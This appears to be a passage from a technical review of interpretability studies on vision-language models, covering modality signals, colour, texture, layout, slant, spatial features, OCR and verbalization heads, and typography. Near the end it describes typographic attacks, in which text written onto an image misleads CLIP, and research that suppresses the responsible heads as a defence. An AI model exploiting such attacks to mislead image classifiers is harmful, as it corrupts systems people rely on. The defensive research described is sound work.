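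The marker experiments meet this standard, because the picture and the words stay the same while the attribution changes. Restoring the saved hidden states also shows that a caption's words carry part of the label. The evidence for images is less specific. The models still recognise an image when its marker is wrong, so something in the visual tokens must identify it. That could be a direction shared by all visual tokens or the content itself, since a photograph contains much more detail than a short caption.

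A direct test would combine the two approaches. In a prompt with a mismatched image and caption, a researcher could swap the average components of the visual and caption tokens along the modality direction, keeping each token's length fixed. If the model then reported the caption as the image, and equally large changes in random directions had no such effect, the modality direction would be acting as a flag. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report this test. The test may be difficult because an image spans hundreds of tokens, which Hua and colleagues give as one reason they could not isolate a compact direction for modality.

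## Features for texture, colour, layout and position

A caption such as "A dog runs on a beach" omits most of what the photograph shows, including the ripples in the sand, the exact brown of the coat and the dog's place in the frame. If training text seldom mentions a property, the model is less likely to connect it with words. Texture, colour, layout and position are therefore good places to look for image-only features. Researchers have found plenty of this information inside multimodal models, but have less often shown that the models use it. Some of it is also more closely tied to words than sparse captions would suggest.

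### Colour and texture

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an open model with a Llama 3 backbone. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and blacked out everything except the most active patches. They then used a larger multimodal model to describe what the remaining patches had in common. According to its description, one feature responded to a "bright glowing and fiery color".

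To check the descriptions, they had a segmentation program outline whatever in the image matched the description, and compared that region with the active patches:

IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

Across a sample of 5,000 features, the overlap averaged 0.39 for materials, 0.21 for textures, 0.19 for objects and 0.10 for colours, compared with about 0.01 or less for random images. The low figure for colours may partly reflect the program, which outlines objects such as a dog better than effects such as a fiery glow. But human raters also accepted only 60 percent of the colour descriptions, compared with 80 percent for textures and 95 percent for materials. These percentages are rough because the raters checked only 60 descriptions across six categories. The categories are also imprecise, since one of the published examples of a "texture" is written words.

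Zhang, Shen and colleagues regard such low-level features as a key difference between multimodal and text-only models. When the model saw a picture of smiling emojis, the happiness feature was only the 78th strongest, and many low-level features were also active. Their overlap scores come from images alone, so they cannot rule out that a feature for red patches also activates on the word "red". Their quantitative steering test covered 100 object features, 11 of which changed the model's description of a blank white picture. It did not include colour or texture features.

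Experiments that alter the picture give better evidence that these properties matter. Du and colleagues found that recolouring a bus changed most of Qwen3-VL's answers about its colour. To test texture, *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduced COCO photographs to edge drawings, which keep the outlines of objects but remove their colour and texture. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy at naming objects fell from 67.5 to 52.4 percent. Shuffling patches of the image, which breaks up the outlines but keeps most of the texture and colour, reduced accuracy only to 65.2 percent. Edge drawings are also unlike most photographs the model saw in training, which may explain part of the larger drop. Because the experiment changed only the picture, it can't identify which internal features carry the texture.

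### More shared features in deeper layers

Whether a feature responds only to images also depends on the layer. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, using a mix of image and text tokens. Human raters separately described the images and the text that activated each feature, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. Features with matching descriptions counted as multimodal.

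The shares of multimodal features and multimodal neurons both rose with depth. Raters judged at most a few dozen features per layer, so the trend is more certain than its exact size. A feature that failed the test could be an image feature, but it could also respond only to text or have no clear meaning in one modality.

Visual tokens also seem to matter least in the deeper layers. Rajaram and colleagues set the hidden states of all visual tokens to zero at a single layer. Doing this at an early layer made the model's descriptions incoherent, but doing it after layer 12 had a negligible effect on coherence. By then the text tokens had apparently collected most of what they needed from the image. The test scored coherence but not accuracy, so visual tokens could still supply details in later layers. Still, much of the increase in shared features seems to come too late to explain how the model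 extracts information from the image.

Steering experiments support the same conclusion. Rajaram and colleagues computed directions between pairs of object classes, such as hay and pizza, and added them to the visual tokens. Directions computed from images changed the model's descriptions, most effectively in early layers. Directions computed from the class names worked no better than random ones, much like the failed text edits in Gemma-2-2B.

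The successful edits also left other properties of the image intact. After an edit towards "pizza", a picture of hay bales on a farm became a picnic, still outdoors. Two lions became two people in lion costumes and then, with a stronger edit, two people with backpacks. The direction for an object's class seems to encode little about how many objects there are or where the scene takes place, although this is based on a handful of examples.

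### Layout

Photographers care about symmetry, balance and the rule of thirds, which recommends placing the subject about a third of the way across the frame. Captions almost never mention these. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 represent them anyway, using photographs that people had rated on 11 attributes. At each layer, Ryu and Yanaka averaged the hidden states of the text tokens and trained a linear model to predict the ratings from the average. For comparison, they did the same with image representations from DINOv3, an image-only encoder. The table gives the best rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

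| Attribute | Best multimodal model | Model and layer | Best DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid colour | 0.696 | Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 0 | 0.686 |
| Colour harmony | 0.523 | Qwen3-VL-4B, layer 9 | 0.482 |
| Repetition | 0.461 | Qwen3-VL-2B, layer 3 | 0.451 |
| Balance | 0.332 | Qwen3-VL-4B, layer 0 | 0.317 |
| Symmetry | 0.329 | Qwen3-VL-4B, layer 14 | 0.313 |
| Rule of thirds | 0.288 | Qwen3-VL-2B, layer 11 | 0.230 |
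| Content | 0.633 | Qwen3-VL-2B, layer 10 | 0.579 |

Vivid colour, repetition, balance and symmetry are about as easy to predict from DINOv3 as from the multimodal models, so a model can evidently learn them without language. The multimodal models have a clearer lead on content, colour harmony and the rule of thirds. The table's comparison slightly favours the multimodal models because it uses the best layer of five of them but of only two versions of DINOv3.

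The layout correlations are modest, and some may come from the subject matter, since a symmetrical photograph often shows a building. Ryu and Yanaka did not edit any of these directions, so it is unknown whether the models use them. They did find some of the information in the hidden states of text tokens, so it spreads beyond the visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they found vivid colour there from layer 0 onwards.

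### Comparing features before and after visual training

Researchers have also removed features linked to position. To find candidates, they compared a language model's features before and after it learned to process images. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for LLaVA-MORE, a multimodal model built on Llama-3.1-8B. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* turned the procedure into a method called MMDiff and extended it to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

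The procedure starts with an SAE trained on the original language model. Researchers continue its training on the multimodal model's hidden states while it answers 50,000 questions about images. Because the SAE starts from its old features, feature number 15,870 before this training still corresponds to number 15,870 afterwards, and the two directions can be compared:

c = cos(d_before, d_after)

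A low value means the feature now represents something else. The researchers keep features whose c is in the lowest quarter and whose average squared activation on image questions is above a small threshold. About 5 percent of features in LLaVA-MORE, 20 percent in PaliGemma 2 and 13 percent in InternVL3.5 meet both criteria.

Next they look for features that activate more often when a question contains a word such as "left" or "behind". Such a feature might respond only to the word, so they replace the question with a more neutral prompt, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and discard features that stop activating. This leaves 711 spatial features in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2. The new prompt still asks about arrangement, but using it excludes features tied to one particular word.

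Naghashyar and colleagues call the selected features "vision-preferring", but these are features of text tokens, not visual tokens. The SAEs were trained only on text tokens, and the researchers measured activation at text tokens while the model answered questions about images. MMDiff acknowledges that this measure cannot separate the influence of the image from that of the question. However, changing the image while keeping the text fixed lowered the features' average activation, so the image does contribute. The features are best understood as places where the language backbone holds spatial information after it has been passed on from the visual tokens.

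### Removing spatial features

To test whether the model uses a feature, MMDiff removes the feature's direction from the hidden states of text tokens at every layer, using the same subtraction that removes the modality direction. The test questions come from Visual Spatial Reasoning, a collection of images paired with statements such as "The cat is behind the sofa", which the model judges true or false. MMDiff tests each feature on questions about the relation it seems to represent. The controls are general questions about images and statements about non-spatial relations such as "wears" or "holds". The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

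| Model | Layer | Relation | Questions on that relation | General questions | Non-spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 7 | above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 11 | across from | −13.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 9 | right side of | −30.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 14 | close to | −18.3 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 13 | behind | −8.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

For the top features, spatial accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5, or about 12 points overall. Accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. In PaliGemma 2, spatial accuracy fell by only 0.5 points for random features from the same layers. This is good evidence that the directions matter for spatial questions in particular.

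The 12-point figure measures the drop on the relation each feature fits best, not a general loss of spatial ability. MMDiff also ranks the top features by the size of the drop, which favours features that happened to show a large drop on a small set of questions. The 13.3-point drop for "across from", for example, amounts to about a dozen answers out of 94. One of PaliGemma 2's top ten "spatial" features corresponds to "consists of", which concerns parts more than position.

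Comparing with the original language model was important for finding these features. When MMDiff selected features only by how much more often they activated on spatial questions, removing them lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9 points, so they mattered well beyond spatial questions. An SAE trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE did even worse. Its ten most promising features all activated on every spatial example, and removing them had no effect.

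MMDiff also removed the same PaliGemma 2 directions from an earlier version of the model, which had its vision encoder and projector but had not been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). Accuracy fell by an average of about 3 points in the earlier version and 12 in the later one. The drop for "right side of" grew from 2 to 31 points, while the drop for "ahead of" was 10 points in both versions. MMDiff concludes that the model acquired most of these features during multimodal fine-tuning. But the features were chosen for their effect in the later model, so a smaller effect in the earlier one is to be expected. If the earlier version was also worse at judging the statements, its accuracy had less room to fall.

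### Attention heads that drive spatial features

An attention head is one of several units in a layer that copy information between tokens, each with its own pattern of attention. To find the heads that activate the spatial features, Naghashyar and colleagues compared a normal run with one in which an average vector replaced every visual token. Testing each head separately would take thousands of runs, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

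effect ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∇ₐ(h·d)

Here a is the input to a head, and h·d is the strength of the spatial feature in a later hidden state. The gradient ∇ₐ measures how much a small change in a would change that strength.

In LLaVA-MORE, heads 1 and 18 of layer 13 ranked among the top three for both "in front of" and "at the back of", whether the gradient came from the normal run or the altered run. Layer 13 cannot influence the "above" feature in layer 7, and the best candidate for that feature was head 17 of layer 5. On questions about what is on top of something, head 1 of layer 13 attended to the relevant part of the image, while low-ranked heads did not.

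These heads may not be specifically spatial. Naghashyar and colleagues found that they also attend to relevant objects when the question isn't about position, so they could be locating whatever the question mentions. The gradient estimate is also approximate, and ablating the heads would be a stronger test of their role.

### Slant from texture

Texture also carries information about shape. When a dotted surface tilts away from the viewer, the dots look smaller and flatter towards the far end. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to create images in which texture is the only clue to slant. Each image shows two flat surfaces that meet in a fold, either convex like a ridge or concave like a valley.

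The study distinguishes two kinds of slant. Optical slant corresponds directly to the change in the dots across the image. Physical slant, the actual tilt of the surfaces, also depends on the field of view and on the direction of the fold:

physical slant = optical slant − field of view / 4 for a convex fold
physical slant = optical slant + field of view / 4 for a concave fold

With an optical slant of 40 degrees and a field of view of 40 degrees, the physical slant is 30 degrees for a ridge and 50 degrees for a valley.

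Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues averaged the 64 visual tokens that enter the language backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and trained a linear probe on the result. The probe predicted optical slant with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It also identified the direction of the fold in 96 percent of images. The information appears early in the vision encoder, where R² for optical slant rose from 0.031 before the first layer to 0.992 after it.

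The model's own answers were poor, with an average error of 48.3 degrees. Across 400 test images it gave only three different angles, one of them 208 times. Other models also favoured a few values, such as 0 and 45 degrees. More detailed prompts and worked examples did not help, and one model, Moondream, copied the angle from an example in the prompt. People also make systematic errors on this task, typically judging a slant to be little more than half its true size, but their estimates rise with the true slant.

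The comparison with 0.988 overstates the gap, because the models had to estimate physical slant, not optical slant. For physical slant, the probe's R² in Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 0.828, with an average error of 14.5 degrees, which is still far better than the model's answers. Probes on LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma gave similar results, with R² of about 0.89.

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues attribute the loss of information to the step from visual representation to language, and suggest that training to predict text does little to make a model's numerical answers vary smoothly with the visual input. They ablated all 576 attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL-3B one at a time, and no single ablation restored graded answers. They also point to Chameleon, where R² for physical slant fell from over 0.9 to 0.065 in the last layer. That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chameleon's last hidden state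 at an image position is mainly used to predict the next image symbol, and the text tokens could have picked up the slant many layers earlier.

### Errors despite available evidence

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined how LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer ordinary questions such as "What is the color of the car?" When a model gave the wrong colour, material or shape, the study tested whether the model's visual tokens still contained the right one.

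The VELens probe builds on the logit lens. At each layer, it ranks the whole vocabulary for every patch of the object and computes the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. If "red" ranks above six of seven other colours, the score is 6/7 (0.86). A simple classifier then combines the scores from all layers. A second probe checks whether the model represents the object itself in the right place.

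By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Since the probe can make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound by adding noise to the object:

share with evidence ≥ 1 − (rate of misses) / (rate of misses after noise)

If the probe finds no evidence in 16 percent of errors, and that share rises to 70 percent when noise hides the object, then at most 16/70, or 23 percent, of the errors originally lacked evidence. The actual lower bounds on the share of errors where evidence was present were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen.

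The bound assumes that the probe misses at least as often when evidence is truly absent as it does under noise. This assumption could fail if the probe predicts a property from the object. Bananas are usually yellow, so a probe could predict "yellow" from a banana's shape alone. Noise hides the shape as well as the colour, which would raise the miss rate under noise and make the bound too high.

An intervention only moderately supports the main conclusion. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from the text tokens to the object's patches at every layer. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. The evidence was therefore easier to use where the probe had detected it, but about three quarters of those errors remained.

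Timing may explain some of them. In Qwen2.5-VL, colour words became much easier to read from the visual tokens near the last layers. If the text tokens have mostly stopped taking information from the image by then, as they seem to in LLaVA-NeXT, the colour takes a word-like form too late for them to use. The same information must exist in earlier layers in some other form, because the visual tokens come before the question and cannot receive information from it.

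Ryu and Yanaka found a similar gap in judgments of beauty. They trained a linear model on Qwen3-VL-2B's hidden states to predict how individual people would rate works of art, using 100 ratings from each person. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the real ratings, compared with 0.10 for the scores that Qwen3-VL-2B wrote as text. Qwen3-VL-2B had no information about the person when it wrote those scores, but a linear model trained on general ratings instead of personal ones still reached 0.42. For photographs the gap was small, with 0.60 for the linear model trained on general ratings and 0.50 for the written scores. The hidden states evidently contain information about artworks that the written scores hardly reflect.

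### When answers beat the probe

Spatial position can show the opposite pattern, with the model's answers more accurate than a probe on its vision encoder. Chandhok and colleagues used simple synthetic scenes in which one object is above, below, left or right of another, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. A linear probe on the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 identified the relation about 50 percent of the time. The model's written answers were right 63 percent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter version and 74 percent in the larger one. Its language model alone, without the image, scored 25.6 percent.

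A failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks spatial information. Chandhok and colleagues conclude from one that the vision encoder loses information about spatial arrangement, but the model's answers are right 74 percent of the time, which requires the encoder to pass that information to the language backbone. The probe more likely missed it because it used the average over all patches, which discards much of the information about which patch showed which object. Attention can compare individual patches, so the model has access to information that the probe did not.

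LLaVA-NeXT answered 37.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 49.8 percent for its probe. So even closely related models can differ in whether they use position.

### Names and fine gradations

Models connect images with the names of colours and materials, although these low-level visual features are often described as non-linguistic. VELens compares words, so it could succeed only if the visual tokens of a red car favoured "red" over other colours. In LLaVA it distinguished correct from incorrect colours and materials with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also worked fairly well on colours missing from its training data, so it had not simply learned a separate rule for each colour. Positions such as "above" also have names, and the features that MMDiff removed were active on text tokens.

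The fine gradations of a property might be what stays separate instead. A model might connect a dog's coat with "brown" but not connect its exact shade with any word. The slant results fit this idea, since the visual tokens encode a nearly continuous angle but the answers cluster at a few round numbers. To test this for colour, one could train a probe to predict the exact shade of patches that everyone calls blue. If one then removed the directions for colour words from the hidden states and the probe still worked, the shade would have directions of its own. The colour studies described above do not separate the name from the shade in this way.

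However, models also fail on categories that have names, so gradation cannot be the whole explanation. "Convex" and "concave" are ordinary words, but the models' answers were no better than guesses, even though a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B told the two apart in 96 percent of images. Dog breeds have names too, yet LLaVA-1.5 named the breed correctly only 19.9 percent of the time, while Chandhok and colleagues could identify it from the encoder's output 91.9 percent of the time.

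A simpler explanation is that a model learns to express what its training text requires it to express. Chandhok and colleagues estimate that about 35 percent of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples involve spatial arrangement, but only 0.17 percent involve dog breeds. This compares only two tasks, but the slant study is consistent with the same explanation. When Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,000 labelled images, its accuracy on convex and concave folds rose from 50 to 96.8 percent, and its average error on slant fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees.

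The paper stresses that the fine-tuned model still favours certain angles, so its answers form bands when plotted against the true slant. But the remaining effect is small, since the model gave 171 different answers for test images with at most 200 different true slants. With suitable training, the model learned to state both the named category and most of the gradation in slant.

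## Reading words in images: text-recognition heads and typography

Captions seldom mention texture or slant, whereas the content of a written word is already language. A sign that reads "BAKERY" reaches the model as pixels, like the rest of the photograph, but it has only one correct transcription, while a picture of a bird could lead to "bird", "animal" or "feathers". This makes it easier to trace how a model gets from the image to the word. The word's appearance can vary separately from its content, since "BAKERY" can be large or small, printed or handwritten. If something stays specific to vision after a model has recognised the content, it should show up when the model reads text in images.

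### Heads that attend to printed text

Reading text in images is called optical character recognition (OCR). Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) argued in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* that multimodal models have a distinct class of attention heads for OCR. They contrasted these OCR heads with retrieval heads, which copy words out of long texts.

To find OCR heads, they placed a sentence such as "the passkey is 1234" in a long text, printed the text across 2 to 12 images and asked the model for the number. A head scores a hit on an answer token if the token is correct and the head attends most strongly to a patch that shows part of the printed answer. Then

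OCR score = answer tokens with a hit / all answer tokens

If each digit is one token, a head that attends to the right place for three of the four digits scores 0.75. A head counts as an OCR head if it averages above 0.1 over 1,200 examples and scores above 0.1 on at least a tenth of them. The test for retrieval heads is similar but uses plain text.

Baek and colleagues then masked 20 heads of each kind. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The first two columns are for questions about document images, and the last two are for questions about ordinary text.

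| Model | Masked heads | DocVQA | Multi-page DocVQA | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 76.3 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 49.6 |
| | OCR | 59.7 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| | Retrieval | 67.1 | 62.4 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| | Random | 75.1 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | None | 39.1 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 35.8 |
| | OCR | 24.2 | 20.7 | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| | Retrieval | 38.2 | 36.1 | 58.9 | 25.7 |
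| | Random | 38.3 | 34.6 | 57.6 | 33.5 |

Masking OCR heads lowered scores on documents but hardly affected scores on text, so these heads matter for reading text in images. The evidence that they are a separate class from retrieval heads is weaker, because masking retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B also lowered the document scores.

OCR heads and retrieval heads also overlap more than Baek and colleagues suggest. They report a Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, of 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B. They call these values low, but Jaccard similarity can't be high when one set is much larger than the other, and on average they found 91 percent more OCR heads than retrieval heads. If a model had 191 OCR heads and 100 retrieval heads, a similarity of 0.347 would mean that 75 heads were in both sets, since 75 / (191 + 100 − 75) = 0.347.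 So if the average ratio holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, about three quarters of its retrieval heads are also OCR heads. The same calculation gives about a third for InternVL2-8B.

### The same heads name a bird's wing

Unlike Baek and colleagues, who chose heads by where they attend, Feucht and colleagues chose them by what they output. They placed random English words on photographs and asked the model to transcribe the words. They applied the logit lens to each head's output just before the model answered and recorded the probability of the printed word, averaged over 1,024 images.

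They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages. In all four models tested, doing this to the top 10 percent of heads destroyed the model's ability to transcribe text. Doing it to random heads from the same late layers had less effect.

These heads also attend to things other than text. In one picture, two of them attended to the subtitle when Qwen3-VL-2B was asked to transcribe it, to a mouse when it was asked about the animal, and to a lifesaver when it was asked about the lifesaver's colour. When Feucht and colleagues forced the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a patch showing a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". They therefore call these verbalization heads.

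Ablating these heads in Qwen3-VL-2B did not affect answers to yes/no or counting questions about images. On other questions, such as what type of food a picture shows, it lowered accuracy slightly more than ablating random heads did. This pattern makes sense if the heads fetch content that the model is about to name.

### The verbalization lens

Pointing heads at one patch after another is slow, because each patch needs a separate run. Feucht and colleagues found a shortcut. When an attention head attends to a token with hidden state h, it copies W_O W_V h to the position that is collecting information. Here W_V and W_O are the head's learned value and output matrices. Adding up the matrices of the top 10 percent of heads gives a single matrix

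L = Σ W_O W_V

so that Lh is roughly what all these heads would write if they attended to h together. The verbalization lens applies the logit lens to Lh instead of h.

At layer 0, the lens returned "pathway" for a patch with that word printed on it and "cloud" for a patch of cloud. It also separated COCO images that contain a given object from those that do not, almost perfectly at every layer. The ordinary logit lens did this reliably only in late layers. The lens was only slightly better than the logit lens at locating the object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, its overlap with the object's true outline averaged 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the logit lens.

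The heads are mostly in late layers and never receive hidden states from layer 0. The layer 0 results therefore show that one matrix can extract information about words from visual tokens at that layer, but not that the model does so there.

Edits provide some evidence that the model uses this information. To turn a tractor into a revolver, Feucht and colleagues took the output layer's vectors for both words and passed them backwards through L, keeping only its strongest directions. This gives a vector v for each concept in the space of the visual tokens. They then changed every visual token at every layer:

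h ← h − λ·v_tractor + αλ·v_revolver

where λ is the strength of "tractor" in that token and α is a scaling factor. Tokens with no trace of a tractor stay almost unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B then described a revolver modified to resemble a classic car, which accounts for the wheels and licence plate still in the picture. On 256 photographs, these vectors replaced objects more effectively than the output layer's vectors did directly. This may help explain why text directions failed to change what Gemma-2-2B and LLaVA-NeXT described in earlier experiments: a word's direction may need translating before it works on a visual token. Feucht and colleagues made such edits only in Qwen3-VL models, though.

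The edits also left much of the object's appearance in place. When an edit turned an ant into an iPod for Qwen3-VL-2B, the model described the iPod as having the ant's glossy, reddish-brown finish. The visual tokens therefore encode an object's name and its surface at least partly separately.

### Reading as a form of copying

Both studies above used short answers. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, studied the transcription of running text, tables and formulas, where a model must find the right place in the image again for every token it writes. They first confirmed that attention scores identify important heads in three models built for OCR. In one of them, GLM-OCR, ablating the top heads for tables lowered table accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, by 0.903, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.032.

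They then asked whether general models already have these heads for copying text. They ranked the 336 heads in Qwen2-VL-2B once by OCR score and once by how well each head copies from plain text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas, while chance would give about one shared head. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the numbers were 15, 15 and 13.

Ablation confirmed the link in Qwen2-VL-2B. Ablating the top 20 text-copying heads raised the character error rate in transcribing images from 11 to 62 percent, and ablating the top 20 heads for reading running text lowered recall on a text-only copying task from 0.91 to 0.36. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B were less clear. Ablating its top 27 heads for reading running text lowered recall only from 1.00 to 0.97, although ablating the top heads for tables or formulas lowered it to 0.41 or less. Some text copying in this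 model can evidently continue without the main reading heads.

Huangfu and colleagues also tested what information the shared heads carry. They made pairs of images that differ in a single character and kept each head's attention pattern from the first image. At the patches showing that character, they substituted the value vectors, the content that attention copies, from the second image. In running text, this shifted the model's scores towards the second character by 4.48, compared with 0.66 for random heads. Substituting values at unrelated patches shifted the scores by 0.004. So the heads carry some of the information that identifies the character they attend to, but not all of it, since the shift was too small to change the model's output.

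The heads seem to matter less when the model has nothing to copy. On POPE's yes/no questions about objects, ablating them did not harm answers significantly more than ablating random heads did. Feucht and colleagues also found no effect on yes/no questions. Some of their results suggest that the heads come from the language model. For example, six of the 11 heads that pick requested items out of lists in Qwen3-1.7B, the text-only model inside Qwen3-VL-2B, are also verbalization heads in Qwen3-VL-2B.

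Further training on OCR largely keeps the same heads. After Huangfu and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen models, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads for each task stayed in the top 20, though their relative importance changed. This is weaker evidence about models that specialise in OCR from an early stage, because fine-tuning with only 12,000 examples and small additions to the weights is unlikely to build a new mechanism.

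These Qwen models appear to use the same set of heads to retrieve what they write next, whether it comes from text, a printed word or a picture of an object, rather than having a separate class of OCR heads. InternVL2-8B may be different, since its two kinds of heads overlapped less and masking them had more distinct effects. Huangfu and colleagues did not test that model.

### The depth at which image text matters

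In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) looked for the layer at which text in an image starts to influence a model's answers. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and made a copy of each with the writing painted over. At each layer, they computed the difference between the model's hidden states for the two versions. They found the few directions along which these differences varied most and removed them while the model answered questions about the text. If accuracy falls sharply, the model depends on those directions at that layer.

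| Model | Number of layers | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 8–15 and 25–26 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 16–20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | around 17 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 32 | 3–9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 36 | 2–3 |

The largest drops were between 44 and 75 percentage points in the four models other than Qwen3-VL-8B. When Steinberg and Gal instead painted over random areas without text, the resulting directions had almost no effect, so the painting itself does not cause the drops.

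Steinberg and Gal attribute the later position of the most sensitive layers in Qwen3-VL to its design, which adds more visual features at the first three layers. The other two models receive all their visual information at the input. But the models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data, so three families are too few to identify the cause. The most sensitive layer also depends on the kind of text. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it was layer 18 for everyday photographs, 30 for a general OCR benchmark and 4 for infographics.

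The side effects show how separate reading is from the rest of vision. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing one direction at layer 2 lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69 to 25 percent, so this direction is not very specific to text. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 lowered accuracy by 56 points on text and 2 points on spatial questions, but raised it by 4 points on counting. Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading normally competes with counting, though extending the same removal to layer 20 turned the counting gain into an 18-point loss.

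The findings about these middle layers are compatible with the late heads that Feucht and colleagues found. A model could mark and organise the writing in its middle layers and copy out the word in later ones. The logit lens, which they used to find the heads, is also biased toward late layers.

### From the printed word to the object

The printed word "horse" could activate features for its letters, for horses or for both. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept both in pictures and in writing. It also describes typographic attacks, in which writing added to an image changes how the model classifies it. For example, the model may classify a picture of a dog with "pizza" written across it as a pizza.

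Later work shows that CLIP connects the word with the object only at the end of its processing. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of 143 kinds of object and tested them on images of the printed names, and vice versa. In a CLIP encoder with about a billion parameters, the accuracy of classifiers trained and tested on photographs began to rise steeply about 40 percent of the way through the network. For printed words, the rise began at about 60 percent. Classifiers trained on one kind of image began to work on the other only after 90 percent. The researchers also compared each photograph with the right name and with a similar-looking word, such as "horse" and "house". CLIP clearly favoured the right name only in the deepest layers.

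Two encoders of similar size, trained on images without captions, also learned to recognise objects and printed words, but did not connect the words to the objects. An encoder can therefore learn the shapes of words without learning what they refer to. A larger encoder trained without captions, with 7 billion parameters and more training data, did show some connection between words and objects.

CLIP also has attention heads that seem to specialise in written text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) overlaid wrong labels on photographs and trained linear probes on CLIP's summary vector for each image. The probes' accuracy at identifying the object rose gradually over the layers, while their accuracy at identifying the written label jumped in the second half and passed 99 percent by the end. A few heads just before the jump attend unusually strongly to text. Ablating at most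 a tenth of all heads raised accuracy on the training images with overlaid labels by more than 20 points in every model, and lowered it on normal images by less than 1 point.

Accuracy fell only slightly, partly because Hufe and colleagues stopped adding heads to the set once the drop reached 1 point. But accuracy on most other image collections also stayed within a point. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in five CLIP variants, using a method that finds the heads without labels.

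This separation also appears in models that write text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that suppressing such parts of the encoder also improves multimodal models' accuracy on questions about attacked images. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used images from neuroscience to find units in multimodal models that respond selectively to written words. According to EPFL, their university, a model with these units turned off had trouble reading but could still understand images and language in general.

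The parts most specialised for reading seem to be the early ones that recognise the shapes of words. Most of the heads that later copy the word into the answer are also used for other tasks.

### Font, size and style

Models read words in images far better than they recognise how the words look. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, showed 15 models short texts in 26 fonts and asked four-option questions about colour, font, size and style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic). Random guessing would score 25 percent. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models, which were current in early 2026.

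| Model | Colour | Font | Size | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 80.8 | 52.4 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.6 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.6 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.6 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 52.8 | 60.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.6 | 35.2 | 44.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 98.0 | 46.0 | 66.4 | 27.6 |

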